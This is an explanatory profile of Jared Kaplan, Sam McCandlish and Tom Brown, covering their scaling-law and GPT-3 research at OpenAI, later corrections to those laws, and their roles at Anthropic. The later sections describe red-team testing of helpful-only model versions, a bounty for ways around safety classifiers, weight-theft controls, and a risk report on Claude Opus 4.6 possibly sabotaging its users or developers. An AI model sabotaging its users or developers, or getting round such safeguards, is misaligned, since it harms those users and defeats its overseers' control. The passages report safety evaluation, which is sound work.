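# Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown: from scaling laws at OpenAI to science, training and compute at Anthropic

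## Who the three are and how they came to found Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown are AI researchers who worked together at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and in 2021 helped found its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer, McCandlish its chief architect and Brown its chief compute officer, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). McCandlish concentrates on the first and most general stage of training a model, and Brown on the computing power for training and running models. At OpenAI, the three did much of the work behind scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experimental results that predict how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it.

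### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it produces a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", a model whose parameters are still random spreads its probability thinly over a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, while a decent one might put half of it on "mat".

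Loss measures that difference. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave "mat" a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; at one tenth, it is 2.30; at one, it is zero. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Losses of 0.69 and 2.30 correspond to perplexities of 2 and 10, as if the model were choosing among two or ten equally likely words.

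Pretraining repeats the same exercise across a huge amount of text. The model predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real one, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication) per parameter per token: two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. A model with one million parameters, pretrained on 20 million tokens, therefore needs about 120 trillion FLOP. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would finish in two minutes. GPT-3, the 2020 model whose construction Brown led, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would take the same laptop some ten thousand years. Researchers call this calculation "compute", and they also use the word for the chips and electricity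 behind it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining and differs from it because the model has no text to copy. If the question is 17 times 6, for example, the model writes several answers, and a grader gives one point to each that ends in 102 and nothing to the rest. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded answers more probable. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. RL shapes how the model uses the broad knowledge of language and the world it gained in pretraining.

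### Three routes to OpenAI

Kaplan came to AI late, as an established physicist. He studied physics and mathematics at Stanford and took his doctorate at Harvard in 2009 under the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed. His thesis was on holography, the idea that a theory defined on the boundary of a region can fully describe gravity inside it. According to *Jared Kaplan*, an online profile from NeuronFeed, he then held research posts at the SLAC laboratory and at Stanford before becoming a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In a filmed conversation among the founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, Kaplan said he switched because he had worked in physics for a long time, got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. One of those friends was Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, who had kept showing him what the models could do.

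Kaplan was collaborating with OpenAI by December 2018, when an OpenAI paper on how much data a model can usefully process at each step of training listed him as second author, after McCandlish. NeuronFeed dates his arrival at OpenAI to 2019. He kept his Johns Hopkins affiliation on the scaling papers, so joining OpenAI did not mean leaving the university.

McCandlish is the least documented of the three. According to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*, he studied mathematics and physics at Brandeis University, took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford and was a research lead at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. A profile site is weak evidence for dates, but his publications fit this outline. In 2015 he co-wrote a paper on holography from the Stanford theory group, in the same area of physics as Kaplan's thesis, and he is credited on OpenAI's work from late 2018 onwards. Before he and Kaplan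 looked for simple mathematical regularities in neural networks, both had trained in theoretical physics, where finding such regularities is a central part of the work.

Brown had a quite different background, which he described in August 2025 on *Lightcone*, the podcast of the startup investor Y Combinator. According to *Anthropic Co-founder*, InfoCaptor's automated summary of the episode, he left MIT at 21 and became the first employee of a small company, Linked Language. He then worked at the mobile advertising firm MoPub and co-founded a startup that Y Combinator backed. (Transcription software may have misspelled the smaller companies' names.) Brown learned self-reliance from those years. He compared working at a startup to being a wolf, which has to find its own food, rather than a dog, which waits for somebody to fill its bowl.

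After working at Grouper, another startup, Brown spent about six months teaching himself machine learning. He took online courses, entered data-science competitions on Kaggle and relearned the mathematics while doubting that he was good enough, according to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder*, a second automated summary. He then went to OpenAI, and by 2017 he had co-authored *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and the researchers trained a reward from those choices. That method later became a standard way of making chatbots helpful.

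Brown left OpenAI for a time. At the end of 2017 he was the first author of a paper from Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. *Adversarial Patch* described a printed sticker that could make an image classifier label a banana as a toaster. He then returned to OpenAI to work on language models. Much of his usefulness there came from his startup experience, because by 2019 the obstacle to building a bigger model was often the engineering problem of getting many chips to work on one calculation without wasting most of their time.

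Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown co-wrote two papers in 2020. Kaplan and McCandlish were listed first on the scaling-law paper in January, and Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper in May. Dario Amodei, by then OpenAI's vice president of research, was last author on both, a position that usually goes to the senior scientist. Much of the group that would found Anthropic was already working as a team.

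### The departure

OpenAI announced on December 29, 2020 that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. In a friendly statement, the company said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably put research ahead of products. His sister Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, also left, as did Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, the policy director Jack Clark, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the engineer Benjamin Mann.

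The exact order of events is hard to establish. Lichtenberg writes that seven people quit in January 2021, while NeuronFeed lists McCandlish as leaving OpenAI in 2020. Both could be true if the group decided to leave before the new year and its members left over several weeks. Anthropic dates its founding to January 2021.

Their reasons for leaving OpenAI are somewhat disputed, and the founders themselves give several. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI strongly believed that models would keep improving with more compute, with almost no end in sight. The group also believed strongly that scale alone would not give a model good values, so safety work had to accompany it. Brown gave a similar account on *Lightcone*, describing colleagues from the scaling and safety sides of OpenAI who already worked well together, took the scaling laws seriously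 and wanted an institution that could handle what those laws implied. In the 2024 conversation, the founders described starting a company as more a duty than an ambition.

The third factor was trust. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. His remark implies that the group did not trust OpenAI's leadership enough to stay.

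Outside accounts put more weight on money and power. OpenAI had accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019, begun selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and given Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model that September, three months before the departures. The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes growing distrust between the Amodeis' circle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over the Microsoft deal and how quickly to release GPT-3. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), emphasises a struggle between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman over the language-model work. Both writers interviewed many insiders, but they are still reporting on other people's motives. Shorter profiles are weaker evidence still. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) has a single line about disagreements over developing AI safely and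 names no witness.

Amodei told Fridman it was false that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialisation, and pointed out that its members had built the model OpenAI was selling. He acknowledged that there had been much discussion of how to do the deal, and said the real question was how a company commercialises.

That denial rules out only an objection to selling AI at all, which would be hard to believe anyway given Anthropic's later history. It leaves open the possibility of a dispute over who decided the terms of sale and on what assurances, which would have been about both safety and control. The first-hand accounts are good evidence that the shared bet on scaling was real, since the group had published the research behind it before anyone left. On the question of trust, they are one side's recollections, given years later by people whose company competes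 with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety. Kaplan and McCandlish have also said much less publicly about the break than Amodei has, so we shouldn't assume they shared each of his grievances.

### The first money

Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had funded research on the dangers of advanced AI for years, led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another large donor to that cause, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. The company said it would spend the money on compute-intensive research into more reliable and steerable general-purpose models.

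The list of investors partly supports the founders' story, since people who worried about AI risk were willing to back this particular group before it had a product. But the sum was small compared with Microsoft's billion. Brown recalled on *Lightcone* that success did not look likely, because OpenAI had the money and the famous names while Anthropic had seven co-founders trying to build something during the pandemic.

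### Seven founders or eight

Brown's "seven" leaves out Mann. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, and many others have counted him among the co-founders, with reason, since he worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI with the group and has been at Anthropic since the beginning.

Anthropic formally counts seven co-founders in the prospectus for its public share sale. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, names Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders". Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that a footnote on page 248 discusses Mann. In that footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that people often call Mann a co-founder, but states that the word does not include him elsewhere in the document.

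The distinction has a practical side. The seven are the only initial members of a company that holds one special share, and that share carries 50.1% of the shareholders' votes on most matters. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown therefore each have a say in how it votes, and Mann has none. (A majority of the board's seats lies outside this arrangement, since a separate trust fills them.)

Anthropic has used the term "co-founder" more loosely in everyday contexts. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders at a Bloomberg event in 2024, and seven people appeared in the filmed conversation that December. But twelve days before the filing, the company called Mann a co-founder when it opened its Singapore office, and a spokesperson said afterwards that it was "still fair" to do so, Dina noted. Anthropic has seven co-founders in the legal sense, though an eighth person was there from the start.

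## What their scaling papers found

### How large a batch is worth using

Kaplan and McCandlish's first paper together at OpenAI was about how many chips can usefully work on one training run. A training program usually processes a batch of examples, averages the adjustments calculated from them and then changes the model's parameters once, which counts as one step. Separate chips can handle separate parts of a batch, so a developer with more chips can use bigger batches and finish in fewer steps. Beyond some size, bigger batches stop helping, and in 2018 researchers mostly found that size by trial and error. Batches of more than a million examples worked for a program that played the video game Dota 2, but only thousands or tens of thousands seemed to work for image recognition, and little theory explained the gap.

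McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, treated this as a problem of sampling. The average over all the training data gives the true gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters alters the loss fastest. A batch gives only an estimate of it, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a country. If the examples nearly agree, a small sample is enough. If they pull in many directions, a small batch is mostly noise. The gradient noise scale compares that disagreement with the signal. In its simpler form it is

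noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradients from single examples, added up over all the parameters.

The largest useful batch is roughly equal to the noise scale. Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. In theory, a step with batch size B achieves 1/(1 + 1,000/B) of the best possible improvement, which is 9% for a batch of 100, 50% for 1,000 and 91% for 10,000. Increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation per step and produces 5.5 times the progress, while increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 takes ten times as much again and less than doubles the progress.

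Over a whole training run, the theory gives a trade-off between time and compute:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps, which largely sets the training time, and E is the number of examples processed, which largely sets the compute. S_min and E_min are the lowest values that can reach the same loss. A developer who wants to finish within 10% of the shortest possible time must process 11 times the minimum number of examples. Training at the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

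McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei measured the noise scale on eight kinds of task and compared it with the batch sizes that worked in full training runs. The useful sizes ranged from about 20, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for Dota 2 played by teams of five. They could not run the full comparison for the five-player game and had only the Dota team's batch size as a lower bound. The noise scale usually predicted the useful batch size to within a factor of ten. The prediction is rough, and the three said its derivation rested on "many unfounded assumptions", but it is far better than guessing when the largest useful size is some 500,000 times the smallest. They also found that the noise scale grew as the loss fell, and that at a given loss it depended little on the size of a language model.

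### Loss from size, data and compute

In January 2020, just over a year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, their search for a similar regularity in the loss itself. They trained many Transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Brown was one of four people who wrote the fast Transformer code.

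Loss depended much more on a model's scale than on its shape. A wide 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer design used for GPT-2. Loss followed a power law in each of model size, dataset size and training compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance.

| What limits the model | Fitted loss | Fall in loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% |
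| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% |

A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute formula applies when the developer divides the budget between parameters and data in the best way. According to the paper, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27.

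Suppose a lab has a model with a loss of 3.00 and gets ten times the compute. The new loss is 3.00 × 10^−0.050, or 2.67, a fall of about 11%. To reach it, the lab should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. These factors multiply to about ten because compute is about six FLOP per parameter per token. Halving the loss by the same formula would take about a million times the compute. The returns diminish steeply, but a lab can calculate in advance how far extra compute will reduce the loss.

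Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" because a large model learns more from each token than a small one, and so reaches a given loss sooner. The most compute-efficient plan is to train a big model and stop while it is still improving, at about 10% above the loss it would eventually reach. They estimated that this takes 65% less compute than the usual practice of training until almost no improvement is left, for the same loss, with a model 2.7 times larger. As compute grows, most of the extra data can go into bigger batches, because the useful batch size increases as the loss falls. With ten times the compute, the number of steps rises by only about 7%, so a lab with ten times as many chips could use them without waiting much longer.

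Joel Hestness and colleagues had already reported power laws in deep learning in 2017, and had concluded that data should grow faster than model size. Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors reached the opposite conclusion, and added formulas for language models that covered a huge range and that a developer could use to decide how to spend a budget.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the formulas, though, and pointed out that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. They also found that the formulas had to fail at some point. If data grows as slowly as they advised, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. The two predictions meet at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. In January 2020 that scale seemed many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May,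 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, usually called GPT-3, followed the scaling paper's advice closely, with only 1.7 tokens per parameter. The team also measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to choose batch sizes, which ranged from half a million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest. The loss continued to follow the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, deviating only slightly.

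A lower loss is not much use by itself, so most of the paper is about what the models could do. At the time, researchers normally adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often manage with a few dozen examples in the prompt and no change to its parameters, which is called few-shot learning. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, against a previous best of 68.0%. With examples, it got 86.4%, partly because they made clear that the answer had to be exactly one word. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with them, ahead of systems that had been trained further for the task.

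GPT-3's results were uneven. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.8, while the best specially trained system scored 89.0. It did no better than chance on the SuperGLUE test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given a word spelled backwards, it almost never produced the original. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues compared scores on the clean and affected questions. They found little difference on most tests, but dropped several others.

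Loss fell smoothly as models grew, but the loss curve did not show at what size a model would learn to add. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of two-digit sums right and less than 10% of three-digit sums. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions.

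According to the paper's list of contributions, Dario Amodei designed and led the research. Brown is listed first both among the seven people who built the large models and the software for spreading them over many chips, and among the four who ran the pretraining experiments. Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and used the scaling laws to help decide how big the models and datasets should be. They also showed that larger models learn faster from examples in the prompt, and McCandlish led the analysis of scaling. The list credits the researcher Alec Radford with first showing few-shot learning in language models.

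### The 2022 correction

The 2020 paper correctly predicted that models would keep improving with scale, but its advice on how to divide compute between model size and data did not hold up. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division by finding the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, by trying different model sizes within each of nine fixed compute budgets, and by fitting a single formula to all the results. The best number of parameters grew with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, compared with C^0.73 in the 2020 paper. With ten times the compute, a lab should therefore make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger.

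DeepMind already had Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. GPT-3 scored only 43.9%, but that comparison is less even because Chinchilla had nearly twice GPT-3's training compute.

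The Chinchilla result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The mistake was expensive for the field because other labs had copied the recipe, and most large models of the period were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

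Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably suspected that the learning rate schedule caused the discrepancy, but two later studies found that it was not the main cause. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and it is usually lowered gradually over a run. The 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down, and their results looked worse than they should have.

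In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the original method, then changed one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They started from an exponent of 0.88 rather than 0.73 because the 2020 team had measured 0.88 before using the noise-scale theory to correct for batch size.

| Method | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb |
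|---|---|---|
| The 2020 method, recreated | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest drop came from how the 2020 team counted parameters. A language model uses a table with an entry for every token in its vocabulary to turn tokens into numbers at the input, and a similar table to turn the result into probabilities at the output. The team left these tables out because the loss curves were cleaner without them. The omission matters mainly for small models. The vocabulary table holds about 39 million of the 125 million parameters in the smallest GPT-3 model, but under half a percent of those in the largest. Leaving the tables out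 made small models appear smaller than they were and seem to need less compute than they did, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

The warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed extra data to get through it, and at larger compute budgets, where training continued past the warm-up, the need for data seemed to grow only slowly.

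Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer largely by algebra. They took the formula fitted to DeepMind's results, rewrote it to exclude vocabulary parameters, and applied it to the range of model sizes in the 2020 paper. This gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives the older explanation, that the error came from extrapolating from runs that had not finished training.

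Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and challenged the third estimate in its correction, which came from a single fitted formula. They also challenged that estimate's narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455. Their refit gives 0.51 instead of 0.46, which is closer to equal growth and to DeepMind's other two estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the key results withstand sizeable perturbations. Equal growth is therefore well supported, at least for the kind of training these studies examined.

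The central claim of 2020, that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, held up well. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on it, and agreed that a lab with limited compute should stop training before the loss stops falling. The formula did need a floor, because a pure power law heads towards zero, and no model can predict text perfectly when people do not write predictably. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves would have to level off but saw no sign of it in their data. The DeepMind results imply a floor of around 1.7 or 1.8, in which case ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

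Developers now often deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a small model with extra training can be more economical if many people will use it. The 2020 paper had already noted briefly, in an appendix, that smaller models make sense once the cost of running them is taken into account.

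### From loss to abilities

None of these formulas predicts what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing which inventions are behind it. GPT-3's sudden competence at addition was an early example, and researchers have since argued about how sudden such jumps are.

Part of the answer is that steady improvement can look like a leap when a test gives no credit for near misses. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 6% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets 66%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for this view, and other work which found that some breaks are real and appear when the loss passes a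 threshold. It also cites OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems, extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The average was predictable, though on individual problems a bigger model sometimes did worse.

The usual method forecasts the loss first and then converts it into a test score, so errors in the two stages compound. Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, went straight from compute to score. Their formula is

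−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. It produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose ten times the compute halves −log Q. A score of 25% then becomes 50%, and after further tenfold increases 71% and 84%.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict twelve test scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is accurate enough to help a lab plan its next model, and it is evidence against the view that test scores are too erratic to forecast.

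But the method works only for abilities that smaller models already show. When fitting the curves, the Apple team left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, because those scores were too noisy. GPT-3's arithmetic would have been much harder to predict. The 13-billion-parameter model could hardly do three-digit addition, and the full GPT-3 used nearly 14 times as much compute, about twice as large a jump as the Apple team tested.

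## What each has run at Anthropic

McCandlish was the first of the three to serve as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, and Kaplan succeeded him; both had other jobs at the same time. The officer is the executive who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of published rules tying safeguards to how dangerous its models' abilities are. Scaling laws can forecast a new model's loss but not whether it will be able to help somebody make a weapon, so a developer has to test for that and then decide what safeguards the model needs before release. At Anthropic, much of this work falls to the officer.

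| Founder | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Chief science officer | By October 2024 to the present |
| Kaplan | Responsible scaling officer | From October 2024; unconfirmed for late 2026 |
| McCandlish | Responsible scaling officer | About autumn 2023 to October 2024 |
| McCandlish | Chief technology officer | By October 2024 to October 2025 |
| McCandlish | Chief architect | October 2025 to the present |
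| Brown | Chief compute officer | By 2026 to the present |

According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders' special voting share, in which all three have a say, carries no claim on profits. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose most of the board.

### From McCandlish to Kaplan

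Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, and McCandlish oversaw its first year. The company then reviewed its compliance and found a few lapses, which it lists in its history of the policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out standard ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing or make several attempts, so they may have understated its abilities.

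The scaling papers had left open how to predict a model's abilities, and this led to another lapse. The first RSP called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in compute, but in one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin. Anthropic explained that its methods could not predict abilities that far ahead with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk from all these lapses minimal, though it was assessing its own compliance. The revised policy doubled the interval between rounds of tests to six months.

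Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 15, 2024) named Kaplan as McCandlish's successor. The company also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the many teams involved. In January 2025 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined to work on the policy and on safety planning for highly advanced AI. He reported to Kaplan, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025) in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, so Kaplan managed someone working on the policy as well as signing off on finished reports.

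### Deciding on Claude Opus 4

The clearest example of the officer's work is the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, the RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

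Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company chose a level for Opus 4:

1. The Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities, tested several versions of the model saved during training. Some were "helpful-only" versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide what a model knows.
2. The team put the scores from all the versions into one report. Some versions did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or working independently, so testing only the final one could have missed something.
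3. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed the report and criticised it.
4. The report and the criticism went to the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive, Kaplan and Dario Amodei. The company also consulted outside experts on the results.
5. Kaplan and Amodei decided which level applied. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the test results and had an oversight role, but the final determination belonged to the two executives.

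The results for Opus 4 were ambiguous. It did much better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Several outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. It did rule out the need for ASL-4 and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

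Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes how the company added classifiers, models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked help with weapons. The company ran a bounty programme for people who found ways around the classifiers, and planned to retrain them on any new tricks. The measures deliberately targeted long, step-by-step assistance and did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. They also used extra compute and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

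The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's parameters, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without these filters. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the parameters. It also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. A large model's parameters make a huge file, so a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to copy.

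On May 14, 2025, in the same month as Opus 4's launch, Anthropic amended the RSP so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Kaplan and Amodei therefore applied a standard to Opus 4 that was stricter than ASL-2 but slightly weaker than the ASL-3 of a few weeks earlier.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic had objected that safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" rather than on tests fixed in advance. The Opus 4 decision largely supports this claim, since no test score forced the move to ASL-3 and Amodei and Kaplan could have waited given the same evidence. They were cautious that time, which is some evidence in their favour but doesn't guarantee that they will be cautious with the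 next model.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold has depended more on judgment since then. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developers, so that the decision would not rest on those assessments alone.

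Anthropic rewrote the RSP later that month, and the officer now works mainly through Risk Reports, which cover all the company's publicly released models and some internal ones. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a report every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive approve each report and decide whether its assessment is good enough and what it means for training or releasing models. They then inform the board and the trust.

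The board and the trust must approve a report, along with the two executives, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This is a sensible check, because any developer in a race could make that argument. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out, interprets unclear passages and receives reports of possible violations. If a report of a possible violation concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it.

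Version 3.4 does not name the officer. The last clear public evidence that Kaplan held the post is his 2024 appointment and his work in it afterwards. Whether he still held it in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

### McCandlish and the 2025 reorganisation

When McCandlish handed responsibility for the RSP to Kaplan, Anthropic wrote that McCandlish would continue as chief technology officer. He must have started that job before October 15, 2024, but it is unclear how long before.

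He gave up the role in October 2025, when Anthropic announced that Rahul Patil would replace him. Patil had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe and had run large engineering groups at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. He took charge of engineering for products, compute, infrastructure, inference (running finished models to answer users), data science and security. By then Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers who expected its models to work all day.

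McCandlish became chief architect. He continued to lead pretraining and took on research productivity and RL infrastructure. The change moved him away from running a large engineering organisation and closer to the work he had done at OpenAI. Whoever leads pretraining has to decide how big a model to build, how much text to train it on and how to divide the work among the chips, questions he and Kaplan had studied in their papers.

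RL infrastructure is a separate engineering problem from pretraining. In pretraining, the text already exists and every chip can work through its share at a steady pace. In RL, the model has to write its answers before they can be graded, and some take far longer than others. If the system handles this badly, thousands of expensive chips sit idle until the slowest answer is finished. Putting pretraining and RL infrastructure under one person makes sense because both compete for the same chips and researchers.

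McCandlish has said very little in public. The announcement of his new job quoted Patil and Daniela Amodei, but not him. He took part in the founders' filmed conversation in 2024 and is an author on many papers, but he has given no substantial public account of how he ran Anthropic's engineering, why he changed jobs or how he decides on a training run. The Claude models are the main result of his pretraining work, but many other people built them too, and nobody outside the company can say which decisions were his.

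### Brown and the chips

Anthropic's website describes Brown as leading the technical organisation that obtains, expands and efficiently uses compute, according to *美상무장관·국방부CTO, 앤트로픽 임원과 AI 안전문제 논의* (정, 2026), a Korean article that relays reporting by Bloomberg. The 2025 announcement also put compute under Patil, and Anthropic has not explained exactly how the two men divide responsibility for it.

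Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which most of the AI industry relies on, and also on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic (2026) says this lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best and better protects customers if one platform has trouble. Supply is probably another reason, since a company that can use three kinds of chip can buy from more sellers and depends less on any one of them.

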